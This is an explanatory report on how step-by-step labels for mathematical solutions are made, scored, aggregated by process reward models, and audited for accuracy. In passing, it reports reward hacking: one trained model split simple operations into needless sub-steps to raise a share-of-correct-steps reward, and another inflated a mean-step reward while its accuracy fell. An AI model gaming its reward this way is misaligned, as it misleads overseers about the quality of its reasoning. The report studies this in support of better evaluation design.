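*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* suggests how uncertain adjudicated labels can be. For each of 80 pairs of mathematical solutions, two people from a pool of 17 judged whether both solutions took the same approach. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the authors decided the other 16. A model judge matched the final label on 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs and on 68 of all 80 (85%), so it must have matched the authors on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge may have been wrong about most of the others, but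 6 out of 16 is no better than chance, and a different adjudicator might well have decided the disputed pairs differently.

Statistical models offer a third way, which gives more weight to reliable labellers. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), with an example in which anaesthetists had assessed the same patients. The model estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together:

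1. Start with a provisional label for each step, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and estimate how often each labeller gives each answer to correct and to incorrect steps.
3. Use these rates, and the overall share of incorrect steps, to calculate the probability that each step is incorrect.
4. Go back to the second stage with the new probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

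For one step, the calculation in the third stage multiplies the overall share of a label by the probability of each person's answer. Suppose that 30% of steps are incorrect. Anna catches 90% of incorrect steps, while Ben and Carl catch only 50%, and each of the three wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps. Anna calls a step incorrect, and Ben and Carl call it correct:

- If the step is incorrect: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0675.
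- If the step is correct: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316.

The probability that the step is incorrect is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0316), or about 68%. Anna's label outweighs the other two because she rarely marks a correct step as incorrect, while the other labellers often miss errors.

The model needs many labels from each person to estimate those rates. ProJudgeBench's six labellers would provide enough, but Hard2Verify's 52, with about four solutions each in the first round, would not. The labels must also be independent, which rules out those from a reviewer who has seen the first labeller's answer. First-error labels don't suit the model well, because "step 4" means something different in every solution. Most seriously, the basic model assumes that people make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If a proof misleads most readers in the same way, the model will count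 the one person who labels it correctly as unreliable. Gold questions help because they provide some true labels that don't depend on the other labellers.

### Why labellers can agree and still be wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 steps are incorrect. Ten contain obvious arithmetic mistakes, and the other ten divide by a quantity that might be zero. Two labellers both catch the arithmetic mistakes but overlook the divisions. They agree on all 100 steps, so their kappa is 1, even though they have missed half the errors.

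Labellers may make the same mistake because they had the same training, followed the same unclear rule or read the same faulty reference solution. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if they assigned labels at random, so it can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct judgements.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it sets a limit on accuracy. If each step has one right label, two labellers who give it different labels can't both be right. Two labellers who disagree on 10% of steps therefore have an average accuracy of at most 95%, however high their kappa is, and it can be much lower.

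## How step labels become a score for the whole solution

Once every step has its final label, researchers need a rule for turning the labels into a score for the whole solution. The same labels can give a score of 0% under one rule and almost 90% under another.

Take an invented problem. A pool measures 10 by 6 by 2 metres and already holds 24 cubic metres of water. A pump adds 8 cubic metres an hour and costs 3 dollars an hour to run, plus a hire charge of 20 dollars. Two families share the cost of filling the pool. How much does each pay? A model writes:

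1. The floor measures 10 × 6 = 60 square metres.
2. The full pool holds 60 × 2 = 120 cubic metres.
3. It still needs 120 − 24 = 96 cubic metres.
4. The pump takes 96 / 8 = 12 hours.
5. Twelve hours at 3 dollars cost 12 × 3 = 32 dollars.
6. With the hire charge, the total is 32 + 20 = 52 dollars.
7. Half of that is 52 / 2 = 26 dollars.
8. Each family pays 26 dollars.

Step 5 should give 36 dollars, so the right answer is 28. Steps 6 to 8 follow validly from the mistake.

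### The basic rules

Let n be the number of steps and k the position of the first error. Let yₜ be 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is not. The results for the pool solution depend on how labellers treat steps 6 to 8:

| Rule | Formula | Steps 6–8 incorrect | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Position of the first error | k | 5 | 5 |
| Share of steps before the first error | (k − 1) / n | 4/8 | 4/8 |
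| Share of correct steps | (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| Share with more weight on later steps | (1y₁ + 2y₂ + … + nyₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) | 10/36 | 31/36 |

Only the first three rules give the same result in both columns, so they need no decision about the steps after a mistake.

The position of the first error, k, shows where a solution went wrong, but it is a poor grade on its own because an error at step 5 means something different in a solution of six steps than in one of sixty. Dividing the number of steps before the error by the total number of steps, n, fixes this. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns mathematical problems with pictures, instead divides k by n and gives a flawless solution a score of 1. As printed, that formula also gives 1 to a solution whose only error is in the last step.

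A weighted sum adds credit for the final answer:

w × (share of correct steps) + (1 − w) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0).

The weight w is a matter of judgement. Two benchmarks with human labels have chosen similar weights but treat the steps quite differently.

### StepMathBench

*StepMathAgent* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes StepMathBench, a Chinese-language benchmark of 1,000 solutions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote solutions to the same 200 problems, of which 145 are calculations, 50 are proofs and 5 are open-ended. Six labellers, all with at least a master's degree, divided the solutions into the smallest steps that still carried meaningful information, then labelled every step.

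The team labelled each step correct, incorrect or "correct-but-meaningless". The third label is for a step that is right in isolation but follows from an earlier mistake, like steps 6 and 7 of the pool solution. Such a step scores 0, the same as an incorrect one, so choosing between these two labels doesn't change the total. The team used the third label to trace how errors spread through a solution.

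For a calculation, the steps before the answer are worth six points and the answer four:

score = 6 × (y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁) / (n − 1) + 4 × yₙ, rounded to a whole number.

The pool solution has four correct steps among the first seven and a wrong answer, so it gets 6 × 4/7 = 3.4, which rounds to 3 out of 10. If steps 6 and 7 had earned credit, it would have got 5. A solution with no correct reasoning that guessed the correct answer, 28, would get 4, one point more than the pool solution gets for four correct steps and a multiplication error.

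Proofs and open-ended problems have no separate answer, so their score is ten times the share of correct steps, again rounded. This is generous to proofs, because a ten-step proof whose only false step is the last one still scores 9, even though that error can leave the theorem unproved. When Yang and colleagues needed a right-or-wrong verdict for comparison, they counted any proof with more than 5 points as right. 71% of the proofs passed, though some of those could have had four wrong steps out of ten.

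On the calculation problems, the models gave the right answer 50.1% of the time, and their average score was 6.2. Ignoring rounding, these figures imply that about 70% of the steps before the answer were correct.

The paper reports 95% agreement from "multiple cross-check validations" but does not specify whether this refers to the labels, the step boundaries or the final scores. The labellers also divided the solutions into steps, so two people could have disagreed about what the steps were before judging any of them.

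An average close to the human one can also hide large differences on individual solutions. The team's own verifier averaged 6.6 out of 10, against the labellers' 6.5, and the paper presents this as close alignment with human scoring. But the verifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with the human ones. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for a mark out of ten, it was more lenient, averaging 7.3, but its scores tracked the human ones more closely, with a correlation of 0.70.

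### Seven points for steps, three for the answer, and deductions

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasoningMath-Plus, which scores solutions to 150 problems against human-written lists. Each list, called a "reasoning skeleton", contains 2 to 10 assertions that a correct solution needs. Fourteen models attempted every problem, and three labellers with undergraduate degrees in mathematics or a related field scored the 2,100 solutions. The team averaged the labellers' scores.

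If a skeleton has N assertions and a solution correctly covers M of them, the score is

7 × M/N + 3 (if the answer is right) − redundancy − first error − lack of rigour,

with a minimum of 0. Each deduction is at most one point. The deduction for the first serious error, at position k, is 1 − (k − 1)/N, so early errors cost more.

Suppose the skeleton for the pool problem matches the eight steps. Four are covered, the answer is wrong and the error comes at step 5, so the score is 3.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 3.0. But the labelling guidelines say only that incorrect steps don't count as covered. A labeller who counted "add the hire charge" as covered despite the wrong total, and did the same for steps 7 and 8, would give a score of 5.6.

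In the stricter version, a solution loses seven of the ten points for one multiplication slip, because the slip removes credit for four steps and the answer, and also triggers a deduction. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports the same problem in an automatic grader. A single conceptual error could make a proof miss several checkpoints and also incur a "major error" deduction, so proofs with substantial progress scored 0 out of 7.

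With a skeleton, people fix N in advance, so a model can't change its score by writing more or fewer steps, as it can with a plain share. But a valid solution may take a route that the skeleton doesn't include. The researchers suspect this is why, in their tests, a model judge that saw only the final answer agreed better with the human scores than one guided by the skeleton (a weighted kappa of 0.61 against 0.44).

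The team's automatic version of the score loses the advantage. It starts from the share of valid steps, then subtracts up to five points for an early error and up to three for a length that differs from the skeleton's. For a longer solution, the length deduction is 4r × eʳ, where r is the relative difference in length. If the skeleton has five steps, a flawless six-step solution loses about one point and a flawless eight-step solution loses the full three. These deductions are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the skeleton doesn't prescribe how a model should write.

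These deductions also weaken one of the paper's main findings. Of 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less on the automatic measure, and Zheng, Zhai and colleagues call them "lucky guesses". But a ten-step solution that is twice the expected length and wrong only in its first step would score 9 − 5 − 3 = 1. Some of the 66 may be long solutions that recovered from a faulty first step.

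Adding the deductions to a small verifier's scores raised their correlation with human scores from 0.60 to 0.63. This is weak support for the formula, because the human scores already included deductions for redundancy and early errors.

### When a model scores the steps

To rank solutions with a process reward model, researchers have to combine its step probabilities pₜ into one number. Two rules are common:

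- the product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which estimates the probability that every step is correct;
- the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step.

Lightman and colleagues tried both with the model trained on PRM800K, counting neutral steps first as positive and then as negative. The results are the share of the 500 test problems for which the top-scoring solution had the right answer:

| | Product | Minimum |
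|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by only four problems. OpenAI used the product of the step scores, but noted that it is slightly biased against long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.67 for twenty, while the minimum is 0.98 for both. Some penalty for length is reasonable, because a longer solution has more places for a mistake. The penalty becomes unfair when a solution is longer only because it explains more, or because someone split it into smaller steps.

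The geometric mean, the nth root of the product, removes this effect. Pengfei Zheng's *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compares it with the product in an experiment on missing steps. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, even if the argument needed that step. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. In practice, a model rescores the shortened text and may lower the remaining scores, so the size of the change has to be measured.

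For each problem, the experiment removed a necessary step from a copy of one solution and added the copy to a pool of 32 candidates. It then recorded whether the rule's choice changed. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was much smaller for a newer scoring model from Alibaba's Qwen team. In a subset that rules out one alternative explanation, its choice changed on 12 of 397 grade-school problems with the product and 7 with the geometric mean.

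With the original solutions, the Qwen model selected a right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems, whether it used the product or the geometric mean. On 500 harder problems, it selected a right answer 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. But the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones, so counting right answers can't show which rule selects the better reasoning.

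Other comparisons have the same limitation, and most also find small differences. In *Grounding the Score*, choosing among eight solutions from one smaller model raised the share of right answers from 32.8% to between 39.5% and 41.7%, depending on which of five rules the researchers used. The geometric mean did best and giving more weight to later steps did worst. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the ordinary mean slightly ahead of the minimum, but kept the minimum as its default because a single error invalidates a proof. The maximum did poorly, as one would expect, since one good step can't make up for a bad one.

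Researchers still combine step scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for models trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect, and takes the lowest step score for models whose scores are not probabilities.

### How label errors accumulate

Under the all-correct rule, a small share of wrong labels can make many solution scores wrong. If each label is right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, all the labels in a ten-step solution are right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. At 95% accuracy, the probability is 60%. To get all ten right in 95% of solutions, labels would have to be about 99.5% accurate.

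Label errors are more likely to fail a correct solution than to pass an incorrect one. A correct ten-step solution fails if the labeller wrongly objects to any step, which happens 40% of the time when labels are 95% accurate. A ten-step solution with one incorrect step passes only if the labeller misses that step and accepts the other nine, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. Random label errors therefore make models look worse than they are. If 30% of a model's solutions are correct and the rest have one error each, the measured share of correct solutions would be about 26% with 98% accurate labels and 20% with 95% accurate labels.

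The share of correct steps is much less sensitive to labelling errors. The same model gets 93% of its steps right, and labels that are 95% accurate would lower the measured share to 89%. The sensitivity of a first-error label is between the two, because it depends only on the labels up to the error. If the first error is at step 5, all five labels must be right to locate it, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%.

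These figures assume that labellers make both kinds of mistake equally often and independently. If labellers mostly overlook errors, the all-correct rule makes models look better rather than worse. If their mistakes cluster in a few hard solutions, more solutions have no mislabelled steps.

The final answer is a partial check on the step labels. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge the steps of about 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. It found no incorrect step in 212 of them, but 18 of those had a wrong answer. The judge probably overlooked an error in these 18, although an unfinished solution would give the same result. The researchers also use a stricter measure, the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", which counts a solution only if its answer is right and every step is judged correct. This excludes solutions like those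 18, but still counts any that reach the right answer despite an error the judge overlooked.

### Cutting a solution more finely

The share of correct steps depends on how the solution is divided. If steps 6 to 8 of the pool solution are labelled incorrect, 4 of its 8 steps are correct, or 50%. Splitting each of the first four steps in two would raise the share to 8 of 12, or 67%. Splitting each of steps 6 to 8 in two instead would lower it to 4 of 11, or 36%. Neither split changes the all-correct verdict, because a long step is correct only if all its parts are.

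This holds only for accurate labels. Finer steps mean more labels, and if each label has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right falls from 82% for ten steps to 67% for twenty. But short steps are easier to judge, which may make each label more accurate. Yang and colleagues had their verifier divide solutions into about 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps. As the number of steps rose, the verifier's average scores first moved closer to the human scores, then further away.

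A model in training can raise its score by changing the size of its steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times a verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to raise the share by breaking simple operations into needless sub-steps, and this reward gave the worst test results of the four they compared. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, without an added penalty, the model put its entire solution into one step.

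### Whether the rule changes the ranking of models

Ranking models by the share of correct steps can give a different order from ranking them by the share of correct solutions. Suppose two models write ten-step solutions. The first makes exactly one mistake in each, so 90% of its steps are correct but none of its solutions are. The second solves half its problems perfectly and gets every step wrong from step 3 onward on the rest, so 60% of its steps and half of its solutions are correct.

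Real models usually differ less dramatically, though GPT-5's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Hard2Verify was clearer for whole solutions than for steps. Xie and colleagues compared three versions of one model on 30 competition problems and got the same order under every measure, though the gaps varied:

| Version | Correct steps | Right answers | Right answer and every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
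| Before the training | 60.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| One reward per solution | 80.8% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Rewards for separate steps | 85.2% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

On ReasoningMath-Plus, the leading models were much the same whether the automatic score was a plain average of steps or followed a rule with deductions, but Qwen3-Max rose from third place under the deductions to join Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top under the average. Scores were also closer together under the average, where the last model got 77% of the top score, compared with about 48% under the deductions. Different verifiers judged the steps for the two scores, so the scoring rule may not explain all of these differences.

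### Choosing a rule

The all-correct rule suits a test of whether a model can produce a proof that someone can rely on, but it counts a misprint as heavily as a false theorem. Labels that separate fatal from repairable errors, as AdvancedMathBench's do, would allow a fairer version that fails a proof only for a fatal error. The Open Proof Corpus's judges were similarly tolerant, though they did not use step labels.

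For testing a verifier, the position of the first error is more informative than a verdict on the whole solution. The share of correct steps, preferably scored with error carried forward, is a suitable measure of how much of a solution is sound, provided that all the solutions have steps of similar size or follow the same outline.

Averages are riskier as a training reward. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), which concerns medical questions, trained a model on the mean of its step scores. The reward approached its maximum, but accuracy ended 0.9 points lower than it started. Using the minimum instead stopped the model from raising its reward by adding high-scoring steps, because extra steps can't raise the lowest score.

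## How accurate the labels are

Two labellers can agree and both be wrong, so agreement can't show that a step label is right. To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare the label with something else, such as a mistake they planted, a more careful second reading, an automated check or a formal proof, though all of these have errors too.

### Planted errors

Researchers who put a mistake into a correct solution know where it is and can count how often people find it. *PRMBench* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K with errors of eight kinds, such as circular arguments, missing conditions and contradictions between steps. A ninth group contains only correct solutions that take varied routes. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions, with an average of 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

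Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions. They judged whether each alteration was a plausible mistake of the intended type, and whether it changed the original. More than 92% passed the first check and more than 98% passed the second. If the unchecked solutions are similar, up to 8% of the alterations, or about 500, are not the errors their labels describe. The volunteers knew what kind of error to expect, so these figures don't show how often people find an error unaided.

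In a second exercise, three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent labelled 450 solutions, 50 from each of nine groups. Each volunteer took three groups, so apparently only one person read each solution. Their combined score was 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best models at the time.

The 83.8 is not a percentage of steps. It combines two F1 scores (harmonic means of precision and recall), one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. Equal weights reproduce the published score of GPT-4o, so the calculation is easy to run for invented labellers. With about 16% of steps wrong, as in the benchmark, two very different people would get almost the same score:

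| Invented labeller | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | All steps labelled as in the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 72% | 91% | 83.7 |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90% | 83.8 |

The volunteers probably matched the answer key on about nine steps in ten, but they may have missed anywhere from a tenth to more than a quarter of the errors.

Some of the mismatches may be faults in the key. In one published example, the task is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines, then takes a detour. The key marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong:

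| Step | Content | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The formula for a sum of sines can be used | no, the problem needs a product |
| 9 | States that formula | yes |
| 10–11 | Applies it to sin π/8 + sin 3π/8 | yes |
| 12–13 | Gets √2 | no, the sum is about 1.31 |
| 14 | Notes that this doesn't help with the product | yes |
| 15 | Concludes that the answer is 1/8 | yes, but without a reason |

A labeller who does the mathematics properly and accepts steps 9, 10, 11 and 14 is marked wrong on all four. The answer key would make sense under a rubric that rejects irrelevant steps, but the paper describes this error as counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts established facts.

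Step 16, which the key marks as correct, includes the statement "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A model that hadn't noticed its mistake wouldn't write that. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors in Hard2Verify because such errors may not represent the ones models make naturally. A natural error often comes from a misunderstanding that affects the whole solution. A planted error interrupts sound reasoning, which may make it easier to spot, so a catch rate measured on planted errors may overstate how many natural errors would be caught.

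Other benchmark builders have mostly checked whether the errors they planted are plausible. For *MPBench* (2025), which covers reasoning about text and images, a co-author and two undergraduate volunteers reviewed 300 items and reported agreement above 95%. This is evidence that the alterations are good, but it gives little indication of how well the three reviewers would have labelled the solutions without help.

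### Relabelling a sample

The most direct way to test label accuracy is to have better-qualified people relabel a random sample of solutions from the finished dataset. Searches found no independent audit of this kind for PRM800K, ProcessBench or Hard2Verify, so there is no published error rate to report for them. The teams that built these datasets did check labels during construction, and ProcessBench's team discarded items whose label contradicted the final answer, but these checks removed errors without measuring how many remained.

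PRM800K would be a convenient place to start. Lightman and colleagues released the whole unfiltered dataset, quality-control labels included.

An audit of fact-checking labels suggests what a similar audit of mathematical labels might find. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined benchmarks that test whether models can check factual claims. It used disagreement between models and the human labels to select 344 of 1,749 items, which researchers then inspected by hand. The label was wrong in 117 cases and the model was wrong in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous.

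Those 117 items are 6.7% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 1,405. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions on which one system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" without a random audit.

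Experts can estimate the label error rate without reading every solution by checking those where a verifier disagrees with the labels, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose a verifier disagrees with the labels on 150 of 1,000 solutions. Experts read all 150 and find 60 wrong labels. They also read a random 100 of the other 850 and find 3 wrong labels, which suggests about 26 among all 850. The estimated error rate is (60 + 26) / 1,000, or 8.6%. Checking only the disputed solutions would have given 6%, because it would have missed every error that the verifier and the labellers both made.

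### Two experts and 48 Olympiad proofs

An audit needs a second reading that is better than the first, which is difficult to guarantee for hard proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, scoring each solution as a whole from 0 to 7. The researchers had started from correct solutions, chosen a target grade for each and planted errors meant to lower the score to that grade.

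The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions. Their grades were within one point on 85% and within two points on 94%, and differed by at least three points on the remaining three solutions. The quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76. These figures almost certainly describe the experts' grades before any discussion, because they disagreed on 42% of the solutions.

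If every solution has one right grade, at most 79% of the two experts' grades can be right, so a second expert's opinion can't simply be treated as the truth. The 79% is not an estimate for step labels, since an eight-point scale offers many more ways to disagree than "correct" or "incorrect".

In the same project, the researchers had a language model plant errors in further solutions, and two experts graded 50 of them. Their grades were always within one point of each other, but were within one point of the intended grade only 83% of the time. Since the experts nearly agreed with each other, the most likely explanation is that some planted errors were more serious or less serious than intended.

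### Labels from continuations and from model judges

Human labels can be compared with machine labels without finding more experts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels by training process reward models on them. They belong to the team that built ProcessBench.

One source was continuations, with eight completions from each step. The step counted as correct if any of them reached the known answer. If each completion has probability q of getting there, the step is labelled correct with probability

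1 − (1 − q)⁸.

One automatic method labels a step correct if at least one of eight completions sampled from that step reaches the right answer. If each completion has a 10% chance of doing so, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. That chance is the same whether the step is wrong and the model occasionally recovers from it, or the step is sound and the model can rarely finish the problem. Requiring more than one successful completion made the trained models worse.

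For the second source, a larger Qwen model read the same solutions and judged each step. The third was PRM800K, with its human labels. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and tested it on ProcessBench. It also had each trained model choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven other test sets:

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K part, F1 | Omni-MATH part, F1 | ProcessBench average | Right answer chosen |
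|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, public dataset | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's dataset | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen's dataset | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average on ProcessBench and used the least data. Labels from continuations did well on grade-school problems, where a completion that starts from a wrong step rarely reaches the correct answer, but badly on Olympiad problems. The sources scored almost the same in the last column, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all of them, at 66.2%.

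Choosing by final answer hides the most relevant weakness, which is missing a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Among ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on the public continuation labels located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

These results show how useful the labels are in training, so their accuracy can only be inferred. Only the comparison between the model judge and Qwen's continuations uses the same solutions. PRM800K uses different problems from the others, and a different model wrote its solutions. Its human labels may also have an advantage on a test whose answer key came from people.

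The same paper also shows that filtering automatic labels can remove the advantage of human ones. The team kept only the solutions where the first error was at the same step according to both the judge and the continuations, about 40% of the total. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the one trained on PRM800K.

More recent work confirms that machine-made labels vary greatly in quality. In *Beyond the First Error*, two models that labelled the same solutions by continuation agreed on only 79% of steps, so their average accuracy can't exceed 89.5%. They agreed less as solutions got longer. OpenAI's o1 did much better as a judge, with human checkers accepting 96.3% of its labels, although o1 had helped to settle that test set's answer key.

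In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, people checked 450 step labels, apparently derived from continuations, and corrected 46, or about 10%. They too were reviewing existing labels, so they may have left some errors uncorrected.

### What Lean can settle

For LeanPRM, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without any human labelling:

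1. One of Anthropic's Claude models reads a theorem and writes a proof in a single attempt, pairing each sentence with a Lean step. It receives no feedback, so it can't repair its mistakes, and nobody asks it to make any.
2. Lean checks the formal proof and reports where it fails.
3. A second model call decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the Lean code, and may repair the code once. If the proof passes, this call checks that the sentences state the same mathematics as the code.
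4. The sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing one and everything after it as incorrect.

The "correct" labels seem more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. The model that audited the labels disputed many of the "incorrect" ones but only 1 of the 52 "correct" ones. In each of the two largest error types that the team kept, it judged 13 of 30 marked steps to be sound. If that share held across all 4,264 faulty proofs, more than 1,800 would have their first error marked at a sound step. However, the auditor may have been too lenient, and no person checked its verdicts.

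Acceptance by Lean doesn't fully guarantee that a proof is correct. One training proof labelled correct contained an explicit placeholder, which Lean accepts in place of an argument.

A proof from the project's test set shows how a sentence can fail to match its Lean step. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four multiply to a fourth power. There are nine such primes, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 uses the fact that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so their product is a perfect square. Setting aside such pairs one by one gives at least (n − 512)/2 pairs from n numbers.

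Step 5 is labelled "incorrect" because Lean failed there, and the reason given is that the argument doesn't justify the count. But the sentence is sound as ordinary mathematics. Each round removes two numbers and adds one pair, until at most 512 numbers are left. The gap appears in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Two pairs can have the same root, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4², so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The Lean code for step 5 already counts roots, which probably explains why it failed one step early.

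Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both marked step 6 as the first error. Under the benchmark's exact scoring that answer is wrong, although it fits the prose better than the label does. The gap is easy to close, since two pairs with the same root already give four numbers whose product is a fourth power. This proof is one of 26, out of 200, on which the answers of all four commercial models differed from the labels. The models were wrong on some of these. Two of the four, for example, marked every step of this proof as correct.

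LeanPRM works because one model writes the prose and the code together. Translating an existing proof into Lean is much harder. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalising research can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. The theorems in LeanPRM all came with formal statements, and 98% of the proofs are for theorems from two existing collections. Lean therefore can't yet be used to routinely check the human labels in Hard2Verify or AdvancedMathBench.

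The Lean labels worked well as training data despite their errors. With the same starting model and number of updates, they produced a better verifier than PRM800K on four of five benchmarks; the exception was ProcessBench. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of Olympiad proofs graded by people, the verifier trained on Lean labels had a balanced accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the one trained on PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the labels from that of training on proofs, since PRM800K consists mostly of solutions with a final answer.

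### When the verifier is right and the label is wrong

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%, and a worse one can overtake it by repeating the labellers' errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdict on the 50 wrongly labelled items | right on all 50 | repeats all 50 errors |
| Its mistakes on the other 950 | 20 | 10 |
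| True accuracy | 98% | 94% |
| Score on the benchmark | 93% | 99% |

Verifiers trained on human labels could learn the labellers' habits along with the mathematics. Without an audit of the labels, nobody can tell how much of the gap between today's best verifiers and a perfect score on ProcessBench is due to verifier errors and how much is due to label errors.

Labellers are more likely to miss a subtle gap as models write proofs that few people can follow. Barkallah and colleagues faced a similar problem with 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. These errors occurred naturally, and the authors' corrections are strong evidence that they are real. But the papers may contain other, undisclosed errors, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their count of false alarms as an upper limit.

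Settling disputes of this kind often takes less work than the original labelling. If a verifier rejects a step that people accepted, it can identify the gap or give a counterexample, and an expert only has to check that. If the verifier accepts a step that people rejected, the expert can check the labeller's written explanation instead. This is a good reason to collect explanations, as the AdvancedMathBench and Hard2Verify teams did. Experts should judge the two positions without knowing which came from a person, because otherwise they may simply defend the existing label.

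### Keeping or replacing human labels

The case for replacing human labellers is strong for training data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) cites both the cost of human step labels and the difficulty of getting labellers to agree closely. Filtered machine labels overtook PRM800K on ProcessBench in 2025, and Lean labels have since done so on several tests of proof checking. LeanPRM's results suggest that training can tolerate many wrong labels. The supply of machine labels also grows as models improve, unlike the number of people who can check a research proof.

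Test sets still need human labellers, because a test set labelled by a model can't reveal errors that both the model and the verifier miss. LeanPRM's own test set comes from the same pipeline and Claude models as its training data, so the researchers rely mainly on four outside benchmarks for evidence. People labelled or graded the solutions in three of them.

Human labels are worth keeping for this purpose even if they are no more accurate than a strong model's, as long as their errors fall in different places. That advantage shrinks when labellers see model assessments first, as they did for AdvancedMathBench. It would be safer to use models and proof checkers only after the human labelling, to find labels that need rechecking. Relabelling a few hundred randomly chosen solutions would then provide an error rate for PRM800K, ProcessBench or Hard2Verify, none of which has one yet.
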